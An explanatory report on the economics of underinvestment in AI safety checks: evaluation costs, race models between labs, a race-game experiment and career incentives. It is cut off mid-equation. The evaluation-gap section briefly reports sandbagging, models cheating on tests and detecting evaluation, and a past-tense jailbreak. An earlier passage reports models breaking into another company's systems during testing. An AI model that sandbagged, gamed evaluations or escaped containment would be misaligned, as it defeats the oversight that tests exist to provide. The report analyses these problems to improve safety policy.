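# Short-term incentives and underinvestment in AI safety checks by developers and regional governments

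## What safety checks cost, and what counts as too little

A safety check is any evaluation, red-team test, audit or inspection meant to find out whether an AI system is dangerous, before or while people use it. Companies that build the most capable systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, check their own models, mostly by choice, and let some outside organisations test them. Governments pay for further checks or require companies to pay for them.

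The costs of a safety check come immediately, but the benefits come later, go partly to people who didn't pay for it, and often consist of avoiding an accident. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research with more than 100 expert contributors, argues that companies have weak reasons to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Delay matters most to decision-makers with a short horizon, who count results only up to a near date such as a launch, a bonus, a share sale or an election. But a company with a very long horizon may also spend little, because an accident would mostly hurt other people or because a rival might get to market first, so outsiders can't tell from a small safety budget alone whether a short horizon is the cause.

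### The main kinds of check

A capability test gives a model a set of tasks and scores the results. When the purpose is safety, the tasks involve dangerous skills, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or helping a novice with laboratory work on a pathogen. Evaluators call a fixed, reusable set of tasks a benchmark and use it to compare models.

Red-teaming is less standardised. A group of people, or an automated system, acts as an adversary and looks for ways to make the model misbehave. The team can change its approach as it learns how the model responds, which a fixed benchmark does not allow. The results depend heavily on who is on the team, what instructions they receive, how many rounds of attack they make and how much access the developer gives them.

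A third-party evaluator, meaning an organisation outside the developer, can run either kind of test. Outsiders may notice things the developer's staff overlook, but they usually have less access to the system. An audit is a formal review, internal or external, of a model's performance or of whether an organisation follows its own standards and procedures. An auditor who reviews procedures may find that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, but learn nothing new about the model.

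### The costs in money, staff and time

Most published prices are for general capability benchmarks rather than safety checks, so they give only a rough idea of what safety checks cost. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), published on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, reports that researchers at the Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 to run nine models through nine benchmarks once. A single run is weak evidence, because an AI agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools) may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Eight runs would cost roughly $320,000.

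Tests of dangerous skills can cost more. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Chris Canal, the head of the evaluation company EquiStamp, described a request for a harder cybersecurity benchmark built around unpublished software flaws. His company would have to buy knowledge of such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against hostile governments. The speaker in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities costs perhaps millions of dollars a year.

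These sums are large for a university group but small for a leading developer. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. It would be hard to explain why such a company ever economised on tests if their only cost were the price of running them.

Staff are a scarcer resource. Someone has to design the tasks, read the transcripts and decide whether a strange result comes from the model or a fault in the test. Collecting human results for comparison also takes work. For RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks of up to eight hours each, the evaluation organisation METR collected 71 attempts by human experts. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus for its share sale describes safety research as competing with model development for computing power,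 money and skilled researchers.

Delay is probably the largest cost. Anthropic took in $16.3bn in revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $2.7bn a month. If waiting for test results cost it just 1 per cent of one month's sales, the loss would be $27m, about 85 times the price of the repeated benchmark runs above. The pressure to avoid delay also affects outside testers, some of whom told Axios that they now get days with a model where they once had weeks. Safety concerns do still sometimes hold up work. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that the company disclosed in its public filing that it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns.

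Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models the same trade-off in computing power. His hypothetical lab uses 50 per cent of its chips for capability research, 5 per cent for safety research and 45 per cent for serving customers. These shares are assumptions, and the model covers safety research in general, not only checks. Extra safety work must take chips from one of the other two uses. Taking them from customer services reduces what customers get now but keeps new models on schedule, while taking them from capability research delays the next models and everything they would provide.

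In Gan's scenario, the pace of research varies with the square root of the computing power behind it, so a cut in computing power slows research by a smaller percentage. Moving 5 percentage points of computing power from capability research to safety doubles the lab's safety work. It lowers the research share from 50 to 45 per cent, a 10 per cent cut, but slows research by only about 5 per cent (the square root of 0.9 is about 0.95). Whether the computing power for safety should come from research or from serving customers depends on how much customers would benefit if the research finished early, and in particular on whether the chips this frees can serve them at once.

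Running a check can also be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during safety testing. The cost of a test should therefore include secure isolation and monitoring of the model.

Outsiders can see little of what developers actually spend on safety checks. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that labs regularly disclose information including how they divide their computing power. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that in one week in July, about 6 per cent of Anthropic's computing power for AI research and development went to safety work. Anthropic calls the estimate conservative and notes that some safety research needs people more than chips.

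Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates from the company's accounts that training, research and internal use took at least $5.93bn of computing in the first half of 2026. Six per cent of that would be about $350m. This figure is very rough, because it applies one week's share to six months and combines two categories that may not match. It also covers all safety work, and the portion that went to checks is unknown. The draft prospectus contained no figure for safety research spending.

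### Why a successful check is hard to see

A manager can point to the revenue from a product launch. When a safety check works, the only visible results are a delay and a repair, because the harm it prevented never happens.

Suppose, with invented figures, that each release of a new model carries a 5 per cent chance of a serious accident, and that a good check lowers it to 3 per cent. One lab runs the check on ten releases and another never does. The first lab has a 74 per cent chance of finishing without an accident (0.97^10), compared with 60 per cent for the second. The most likely outcome is that neither has an accident, and a board that compared their records would then conclude that the check had made no difference.

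The benefits of safety checks are hard to measure in real cases too. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The checks changed what the companies did, but nobody can observe whether they also prevented an attack. Anthropic told prospective investors that the returns on its safety investments are currently unclear, and this may simply be accurate.

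A clean test result is ambiguous too, because evaluators may find nothing either when the system is safe or when they lack the time, access or skill to find the fault. Bengio and colleagues warn that finding no risks does not show that the risks are low. A manager can therefore buy a weak check, receive a clean result and appear as diligent as one who paid for a thorough check.

### The three roles of a regional government

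A regional government is one below the national level, such as an American state, a Chinese province or a large city. It has three roles in AI safety checks, each with different costs.

A regional government can require developers to test their systems or publish their findings. California has a law on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects the state's implementation to affect AI governance beyond California. Companies bear most of the cost of such a rule, but the government still has to employ people who can judge the results. Bengio and colleagues observe that some public institutions struggle to build that expertise.

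A region that hosts AI companies and data centres gains jobs, tax revenue and investment. A strict rule puts some of these gains at risk if companies can leave. Bengio and colleagues describe how firms may move between countries to avoid stricter rules. Moving between two regions of one country is likely to be even easier.

When a regional government buys or builds AI systems for its own offices, schools, hospitals or police, it has to pay for any testing from its own budget, and the testing delays the savings it hoped for. Bengio and colleagues note that the incentive to deploy AI quickly, in governments as in other organisations, can leave little opportunity to evaluate the effects on the people concerned.

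One government may have all three roles at once. A state can write strict testing rules for developers but use an untested system in its own benefits office, or inspect its own purchases carefully without scrutinizing a large local employer. Anyone judging its spending on safety checks should therefore specify which role they mean.

### Three benchmarks for underinvestment

Underinvestment means spending less on safety checks than a stated benchmark calls for. Three benchmarks are useful. The first is the organisation's own long-run interest, which counts all its later gains and losses, including those after its present managers have left. The second is the industry's joint interest, which also counts the gains and losses of rival developers. The third is the public interest, which counts everyone's gains and losses.

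In an invented example, a lab can buy a check that lowers the chance of an accident by 2 percentage points. The accident would cost the lab $2bn in lost business and compensation. It would also cost rival labs $3bn, because customers and lawmakers would become wary of all labs, and the public $10bn.

The value of the check is the reduction in probability multiplied by the loss avoided:

- to the lab: 0.02 × $2bn = $40m
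- to the industry: 0.02 × ($2bn + $3bn) = $100m
- to everyone: 0.02 × ($2bn + $3bn + $10bn) = $300m

The manager making the decision expects to leave early and so counts only $10m, a quarter of the lab's gain. Whether anyone buys the check depends on its price, including the cost of delay.

| Price of the check | Manager who leaves early (counts $10m) | Patient lab (counts $40m) | Industry acting jointly (counts $100m) | Public interest (counts $300m) |
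|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5m | buys | buys | buys | worth buying |
| $20m | skips | buys | buys | worth buying |
| $60m | skips | skips | buys | worth buying |
| $200m | skips | skips | skips | worth buying |
| $400m | skips | skips | skips | not worth buying |

If the check costs $20m, the manager's short horizon is the only obstacle, and the lab would buy the check if it paid its managers partly on results ten years out. At $60m that reform wouldn't be enough, because even a perfectly patient lab would refuse to pay when the remaining benefit goes to others. Economists call harm that falls on people other than the decision-maker an externality. An agreement among the labs could secure the check at $60m. At $200m even all the labs acting together would decline, and only someone acting for the public, such as a regulator or a court that made the labs pay for the damage, would have reason to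 insist on the check.

The figure for rivals is the least certain part of this reasoning, because customers might move to another lab after an accident at one. If the rivals gained $1bn instead of losing $3bn, the industry's net loss would be $1bn and the check would be worth $20m to the industry, less than it is worth to the lab alone. The example also leaves out the race to be first, which can make a delay far more costly to one lab than to the industry.

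A regional government faces a similar division. Suppose a tenth of the public's $10bn loss would fall on its own residents. A government that looked decades ahead but counted only those residents would value the check at $20m (0.02 × $1bn), and might reasonably refuse to spend $60m of its own money on an inspection. Its refusal would fall short of the wider public interest even if electoral pressure played no part in the decision.

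### When more checking is not better

In the last row of the table, the check costs $400m, more than all the harm it can be expected to prevent, so a lab that declines it is not underinvesting by any of the three benchmarks. Low spending on checks therefore does not prove neglect. Gan cites a 2024 proposal by Bengio and others that at least a third of AI research budgets should go to safety and ethical use. That share is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 6 per cent, which is a share of computing power, and neither is an estimate of what the next check would achieve.

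A check may also be nearly worthless. The reduction of 2 percentage points in the example could come from a 5 per cent chance that an untested system has the accident, a test that exposes the fault half the time, and a lab that then repairs it in four cases out of five (0.05 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.02). If the test exposed the fault only one time in twenty, the reduction would shrink to 0.2 percentage points. The check would then be worth $4m to the lab and $30m to everyone, which is too little to justify its $60m cost. If the lab intended to release the system whatever the result, the check would be worth nothing.

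Evaluators can spend more on computing than they need to. Researchers who re-examined HELM, a large benchmark from Stanford University, cut its computing cost by a factor of 100 to 200 and obtained nearly the same ranking of models, according to Hugging Face. That result holds for fixed sets of questions. For tests of agents, the best comparable method cuts the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Testing too little can also mislead. On one benchmark for agents, performance could fall from 60 per cent on a single run to 25 per cent when evaluators required success on eight runs in succession. In another case, an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the tasks because of a defect in the test, which more runs would not have fixed.

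Limited knowledge of how to test is the more serious constraint. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which test results before release do not reliably predict how a system will behave in use. They attribute the gap to three weaknesses in current methods.

Many benchmarks do not measure what they claim to measure. Models can often use shortcuts to answer multiple-choice questions correctly, which inflates their scores. Scores can also be too low. In some experiments, models performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging. Some dangerous skills are difficult to test because the test would involve part of the dangerous activity.

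Even a valid benchmark score may be a poor guide to how a model behaves in real use. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

Testers also cannot anticipate every way a system may fail. Researchers have bypassed a model's safety training just by rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense. General-purpose systems have too many uses for any list of tests to cover.

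Bengio and colleagues drew on work published before December 2025, and later accounts agree with them. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios in July 2026 that models increasingly cheat on evaluations and can tell when they are being tested. In its draft prospectus, Anthropic calls this a "significant limitation" on its ability to assess its models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that most evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case, which implies that a clean result deserves less confidence than it usually gets.

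More money would solve part of the problem. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran frontier models with large computing budgets on tasks in several fields and found that tests with a small fixed budget can understate what a model can do. A developer that stops such a test early to save money gets a misleading result, so the criticism that it underinvests is partly justified. Extra computing helps much less when a benchmark measures the wrong skill or a model behaves differently under test.

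The same uncertainty creates what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Imposing checks early may entrench ineffective ones, but people may come to harm while governments wait for firm evidence. An official who postpones a testing rule may be thinking of the next election or may honestly doubt that the test works, and observers cannot tell which from the decision alone.

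However, ignorance of how to test is partly a result of spending too little on research in the past. A better method takes time to develop, and every lab can use it once it is published, so the organisation that paid for it gets only a fraction of the benefit. Research into testing can therefore be underfunded for the same reason as the tests themselves.

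## Impatience, harm to others and the prize for being first

A small budget for safety checks can result from impatience, an externality (harm that falls on others) or a race to be first, and each needs a different remedy. In the earlier example, longer-term pay for managers was enough to overcome impatience, and a court or regulator could deal with the externality. Neither remedy removes the advantage of being first, which the example left out. Economists call this kind of competition a contest, because each party improves its chance of a prize at its rivals' expense. The pressure to rush eases only if the competitors slow down together, for instance under a common rule, a limit or duty that binds them all.

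### Races between patient teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e, the "enmity" between teams, measures how much it minds losing.

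Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. However, the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut adds ε to its risk of disaster. It stops cutting where the gain equals the loss:

se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

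If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams and both μ and e equal to 1, each chooses s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk, because the prize is then too small to justify any cut in safety. Less obviously, if the two teams know their own capabilities, or everyone's, the chance of disaster rises from 50 per cent to about 67 per cent.

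This model does not include time, so the teams have no discount rate and never trade a later gain for an earlier one. They still cut their precautions. A smaller prize would lead them to take more, which longer horizons could not do.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of being first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed humans at a wide range of mental tasks. Spending on safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives.

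The model also has a critical market size, below which a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI. In larger markets, competition makes AGI so dangerous that its expected value to a firm is negative, but firms race anyway. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explains this by saying that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

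Suppose, for illustration, that AGI has a 60 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm $100bn, and a 40 per cent chance of earning its developer $100bn. A firm that builds it has an expected loss of $20bn. If a rival builds it instead, the firm's expected loss is $60bn, because it faces the same risk with no chance of the profit. Racing is therefore the better choice unless the firm can also stop its rivals, even for a manager who plans for the very long term.

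In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also lower the risk, because they can spend more on safety. When the number of firms is above the critical size, it raises the risk. A small safety budget may therefore mean that a firm is short of money or that it has too many rivals, and more funding would help only if the firm is short of money.

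### Splitting one lab's decision into three parts

Gan quantifies all three causes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The model covers the period in which AI progresses from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed. Three labs each decide what share of their computing power to spend on capability research. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out what all three have at stake. Without a catastrophe, each lab has a business worth B, and one also wins a prize Π for commercial leadership.

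Slower research gives safety research more time to reduce the danger. Gan defines V, the "value of a month", as the reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay. Cumulative hazard, H, is the danger added up over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). If that probability is 75 per cent and V is 8.3 per cent, one more month of delay by all three labs would lower the probability to about 73 per cent. In the baseline, V is larger the faster the labs go, so they slow down until V falls to the minimum they will accept for another month of delay. Gan calls this minimum a hurdle, and a higher hurdle means a faster race.

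A racing lab accepts one more month of delay only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

The symbols and their baseline values are:

- N is the number of labs, here 3.
- r is the discount rate, 0.25 per cent a month or 3 per cent a year.
- κ is the sensitivity of the contest to arrival dates, 0.075. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, so a year's head start multiplies them by about 2.5.
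- π is the prize's share of everything at stake, Π/(Π + NB). It is 0.5 here, because the prize is worth as much as the three businesses together.

The formula follows from one lab's gains and losses. When the labs are level, each has a one-in-three chance of the prize, and arriving a month earlier raises that chance by about 1.67 percentage points (0.075 × 1/3 × 2/3). That increase is worth 2.5 per cent of the lab's expected stake, and getting the money a month sooner is worth another 0.25 per cent, for a total gain of 2.75 per cent.

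Waiting reduces the danger, but a lab that waits a month alone removes only a third of V, because the other two are still going at full speed. The reduction protects all three labs, but the lab that waits counts only the benefit to itself. It therefore waits if V/3 is at least 2.75 per cent, which means V must be at least 8.25 per cent (Gan rounds this to 8.3). Three labs acting together would compare the whole of V with 0.25 per cent, because one of them wins the prize whatever speed they agree on.

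The racing hurdle has three parts:

- discounting: r = 0.25 per cent a month
- the externality: (N − 1)r = 0.50 per cent
- the contest: κ(N − 1)π = 7.5 per cent

The contest matters for safety checks because, as noted earlier, delay is probably their largest cost. With a prize of $6bn, losing 1.67 percentage points of the chance of winning by waiting a month would cost a lab $100m on average. A check worth $40m to a patient lab would then not justify the wait, even if the test itself were free. If all three labs waited a month, together they would lose none of the prize money.

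Gan also calculates what the labs would do without one or both of the forces that keep them from acting jointly. Every case still includes ordinary discounting of 3 per cent a year.

| What affects the lab's choice | Hurdle (per cent a month) | Computing power spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and externality | 8.3 | 50% | 75% |
| Externality only | 0.75 | 0.33% | 12% |
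| Contest only | 2.75 | 3.1% | 33% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25 | 0.06% | 6% |

Making all three labs perfectly patient (r = 0), with nothing else changed, would lower the hurdle only from 8.25 to 7.5 per cent.

Without a prize for being first, the labs would have to be much more impatient to race this hard. The hurdle would be Nr, which for three labs reaches 8.25 per cent when r is 2.75 per cent a month. At that rate a lab would value a dollar due in a year at 72 cents and a dollar due in five years at 19 cents, compared with 97 and 86 cents at Gan's rate. A company that discounted so steeply would struggle to justify a research programme that took five years to pay off. If the externality were absent as well, r would have to be 8.25 per cent a month, and a dollar due in a year would be worth only 37 cents.

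The 2.75 per cent in the table is the hurdle for a lab that faces the contest but counts all the hazard it adds. It is a different quantity from the other 2.75 per cent, and the two are equal because each is a third of 8.25.

### How firm the split is

The contest's share of the risk depends on whether the contest or the externality is removed first. Coordination lowers the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first accounts for 63 of those points, or 91 per cent. Removing the externality first lowers the probability from 75 to 33 per cent, and removing the contest afterwards then accounts for 39 per cent of the total reduction. Gan's average over the two orders is 65 per cent. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the benefit of waiting needs three times as much benefit to offset any private gain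 from speed, including a better chance of the prize.

The contest's share shrinks further when the danger is lower. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the two orders give shares of 69 and 20 per cent. Their average is 44 per cent, so by that measure the externality is the larger cause.

A more serious weakness for studying short horizons is that Gan calculated the contest's part as a remainder. He did not observe how much a head start is worth to a real lab. He assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, calculated V at that share, subtracted discounting and the externality, and attributed the rest to the contest. Any other source of hurry, such as a manager waiting for a bonus, would end up in the same remainder. If the people in charge really discounted at 1 per cent a month, discounting and the externality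 together would come to 3 per cent and the contest's part would shrink to 5.25. We can use the calculation to work out how much impatience would account for the contest's part, but not how much impatience there is.

The other inputs are also assumptions. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan describes the numbers as a scenario, not estimates. The calibration fails if the period is shorter than about 13 months, because no value of κ then makes labs choose the assumed 50 per cent. It also fails if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 per cent. At 10 per cent, another month of delay is worth only 0.63 per cent, less than the 0.75 per cent that discounting and the externality require. Labs would then race at least that fast even without a prize.

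Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10 per cent. Those answers are not directly comparable with his own figure, which assumes a full-speed race, because the surveys did not make that assumption. Still, a lab leader who believes the risk is low may hurry for that reason, and neither longer horizons nor a smaller prize would change that belief.

Adding competitors usually makes matters worse in all three models. Gan's hurdle rises from 5.0 per cent a month with two labs to 8.3 with three and 10.6 with four. But if every new lab brings its own fixed amount of danger, the contest's contribution peaks at three labs and then declines. Armstrong and colleagues also found that extra teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. The winner is then more likely to be a strong team that has no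 need to cut corners.

Gan's model contains no employees, managers or elections, so it cannot show whether any of them contributes to short-sightedness. It also fixes the share of computing power for safety at 5 per cent, so it describes how the pressure to hurry shortens the time available for checks, but not what determines the size of the testing budget. Its externality covers only the losses of rival labs. Of the three benchmarks for underinvestment, the common rule in the table therefore meets the one based on the industry's joint interest. The public would have reason to want still more caution, because the model leaves out the public's own losses.

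### Whether patience helps in a race

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would too. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer it but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. These answers are better explained by competition to be first than by impatience, though such statements are easy to make.

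In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange and study two firms that advance at the same speed until each stops for good. The further a firm gets, the more it earns and the less its rival earns, but progress may also cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, they take the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, but no further than a firm would if it kept wrongly expecting its rival to stop.

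Neither limit depends on the discount rate. At every moment, a firm weighs the percentage by which further progress would raise its later profits against the chance that this progress would destroy them. Patience increases the value of the possible gain and the possible loss in the same proportion, so it cancels out. The resulting risk-taking, the economists write, "arises even with risk-neutral, patient agents."

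The same economists reached a different result in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), where firms can pause and resume. In this model, safety knowledge advances at a steady pace, slower than the firms' top speed. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only when the leading firm is ahead of safety knowledge. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by keeping level with safety knowledge. Only racing is stable when the danger is low, and only pacing is when it is high. In between, either can persist, depending on how each firm expects the other to react.

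Greater patience never works against pacing in this model, and it favours pacing if the danger grows as the leader moves further ahead of safety. In that case the greatest danger comes late in the race, and an impatient firm gives it little weight. If the danger is the same at any distance, patience makes no difference. In one of the paper's examples, the firms have a discount rate of 3 per unit of the model's abstract time, and both racing and pacing are possible. Recalculating the example with more patient firms, at a rate of 2, leaves only pacing, while less patient firms, at a rate of 8, can only race.

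Impatience can therefore do harm that Gan's addition leaves out. His labs each pick one research share and keep it, so they cannot reward rivals for restraint or punish them for haste. Firms that can respond to each other may keep a contest under control, but only if they care enough about later losses. In such a setting, an agreement to slow down could be more stable if the people in charge cared more about the long term, even though the prize would not shrink.

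Secrecy also makes restraint harder. If rivals learn of a new model only when a firm releases it, the firm can race unnoticed until then and keep the lead it has built. More patience would not help rivals detect this sooner. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing may survive a short delay between development and release but not a long one.

### How people behave in a race game

Evidence on how people behave in such races is thin. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants online as rival technology companies. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an Unsafe choice moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points each round, 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival chose Safe and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival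 chose Unsafe. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. The player in front at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

Each Unsafe choice raised the player's risk of a setback. A player who chose Unsafe in every round faced the maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, and those who did lost everything they had earned in the race.

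Of the three causes, the game includes only the prize for being first. A setback hurts only the player who suffers it, so there is no externality, and the race is too short for impatience to matter much. Every pair competed under the same rules, and no group played without a rival, so we cannot tell from the results whether competition made people less careful.

The researchers had registered their main predictions in advance, and the data supported none of them. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and a separate test of their attitude to risk did not predict their choices. Their choices did differ in a version the researchers added later, where the maximum risk was 10 per cent, so players did not ignore the risk altogether.

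The finding in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis that the researchers carried out after these results. It covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people, from the second round onwards. The clearest pattern was that, for a player who had just chosen Safe and was in an average position, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

The effect of falling behind is much less certain. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. That estimate is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048) in one version of the full analysis. In the other version, which leaves out the player's first-round choice, the effect is smaller and not significant (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect reversed, and those who were ahead were more likely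 to choose Unsafe again.

There may also be a simpler explanation than fear of losing. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a follow-up in which language models played the same game, points out that both companies build up risk but only the one in front can suffer for it. A player who expects to lose therefore risks almost nothing by choosing Unsafe. A lab that is behind in a real race is not protected in this way if a catastrophe would destroy every lab's business. The experiment gives some support to the idea that carelessness spreads from one competitor to another, but it is weak evidence that the lab in last place is the most dangerous.

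### Patient firms and impatient people

AI companies' spending seems inconsistent with any explanation based on impatience. Anthropic, for example, spends billions of dollars on computing for training and research, and much of that can pay off only through AI models it has yet to sell. A company that cared only about the next quarter would keep the money or spend it on advertising. If the same company spends little on safety checks, harm to others and the prize for being first look like better explanations, and in the theoretical models above they are enough to produce underinvestment.

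This is a good argument against the claim that AI companies as a whole discount the future steeply, but it is less convincing about the people who work in them. The manager who decides whether to postpone a release may expect to leave in three years, even if the company's owners plan for decades.

Suppose, in a small change to Gan's arithmetic, that the manager has a 2.5 per cent chance of leaving in any month (an average stay of 40 months) and gets nothing from what happens afterwards. Added to the ordinary 0.25 per cent, this gives a personal discount rate of 2.75 per cent a month, exactly the rate at which three labs with no prize to compete for would race as hard as Gan's labs do. An average stay of a little over three years is not extreme, so the impatience that looked implausible for a company is quite possible for a manager. If the contest were present too, the hurdle would rise to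 15.75 per cent.

The assumption that the manager gets nothing after leaving is probably too strong. Many managers keep shares in a company they have left, and many would care about a catastrophe no matter who employed them. Both would lower the personal discount rate, perhaps by a lot.

Impatient managers may approve expensive long-term research but not a safety check partly because other people can see the research. Investors will pay today for profits they expect in ten years, and a manager can take credit for a promising model long before it earns anything. Managers get no such credit, then or later, for preventing an accident. If so, part of the problem is measurement, and delaying managers' rewards would not be enough while the company still could not tell which of them had prevented an accident.

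The patient-firm objection narrows the argument about short horizons but does not refute it. Impatience has to work through particular people and the rewards they face, which the race models leave out.

The three causes should also produce different patterns of spending. An impatient lab would spend less on checks just before a launch or a share sale, even if it had no competitors. A lab racing to be first would spend more on checks when it had a secure lead and less when a rival caught up. A lab that ignored harm to others would test carefully for faults that drive away customers but neglect dangers to other people. In practice these patterns overlap, because labs often time their launches to match a rival's.

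A regional government can also have all three problems. A longer term of office might stop a governor from postponing an inspection until after an election, but it would give the governor no reason to consider accidents in other states, and a local AI company could still leave the state.

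## What careers inside AI labs reward

A company may plan for decades, but the people who build and test its models also have to think about their next performance review. A launch has a known date, and colleagues and future employers know who worked on it, but nobody sees an accident that a safety check prevented. Pay, promotion and reputation depend on what people can see, and an engineer who neglects a risk may have left before it causes any harm. Ambitious staff therefore have reason to spend less time on safety checks and more on launches, even if the company's owners would prefer more checks.

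Each step in this argument could be wrong. The theory behind it is well established in economics, but the evidence that AI labs work this way is patchy.

### One engineer's week

A multitask problem arises when strong rewards for an easily measured duty draw effort away from one that is hard to measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the example of teachers paid by their pupils' test scores, who may drill basic skills and neglect creative thinking. In the relevant version of its model, the personal burden of working depends only on the total attention an employee gives to all tasks, so a bigger reward for one task pulls attention away from the others.

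Suppose an engineer divides a 40-hour week between shipping and checking. Each task's value to the lab, in thousands of dollars, is the square root of the hours spent on it, so the first hours on each task add the most value. The lab does best with 20 hours of each, worth about $8,900 in total (√20 + √20 ≈ 8.94).

If the engineer's career rewards results in shipping three times as much as equally valuable results in checking, the engineer will choose hours of shipping, s, and checking, c, to maximize 3√s + √c. The best choice is s = 9c, or 36 hours of shipping and 4 of checking.

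| Career reward for shipping, compared with checking | Hours shipping | Hours checking | Value to the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 20 | 20 | $8,900 |
| Twice as large | 32 | 8 | $8,500 |
| Three times as large | 36 | 4 | $8,000 |

In the last row, checking has fallen by four-fifths, but the lab has lost only about 11 per cent of the week's value, a loss it could easily overlook. A bonus for shipping might also make the engineer work longer, but at the same proportions the engineer would have to work 50 hours a week to get back to $8,900, and the lab would still have to pay the bonus.

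Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a fixed wage can be better than a bonus even when an employer can measure output well. An engineer who gains nothing extra from either task has no reason to refuse a request to split the week equally between them.

The lab could also try to reward checking, for instance with a bonus for every release that causes no accident. In the earlier example, a check lowered the chance of an accident from 5 to 3 per cent, so the engineer would collect the bonus 97 per cent of the time with the check and 95 per cent of the time without it. The bonus would have to be $50,000 to make up for $1,000 worth of extra effort (0.02 × $50,000 = $1,000), and it would nearly always go to people who would have had no accident even without the check.

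Employees who dislike risk also want compensation for a bonus that depends on luck. In the model, this compensation is ½ra²σ², where r is the employee's aversion to risk, a is the bonus rate and σ² is the variance of the measurement error. Rewarding work therefore costs more when the work is harder to measure.

Counting the tests an engineer runs would be more precise, but it would reward easy tests as much as useful ones. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who gave her students the answers to a state test to improve her performance rating.

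### Reputation early in a career

Abolishing bonuses would not remove the incentive to ship, because staff also want to impress their next employer. Holmstrom (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, models a manager who receives no bonus at all. Output in period t is

y_t = η + a_t + ε_t

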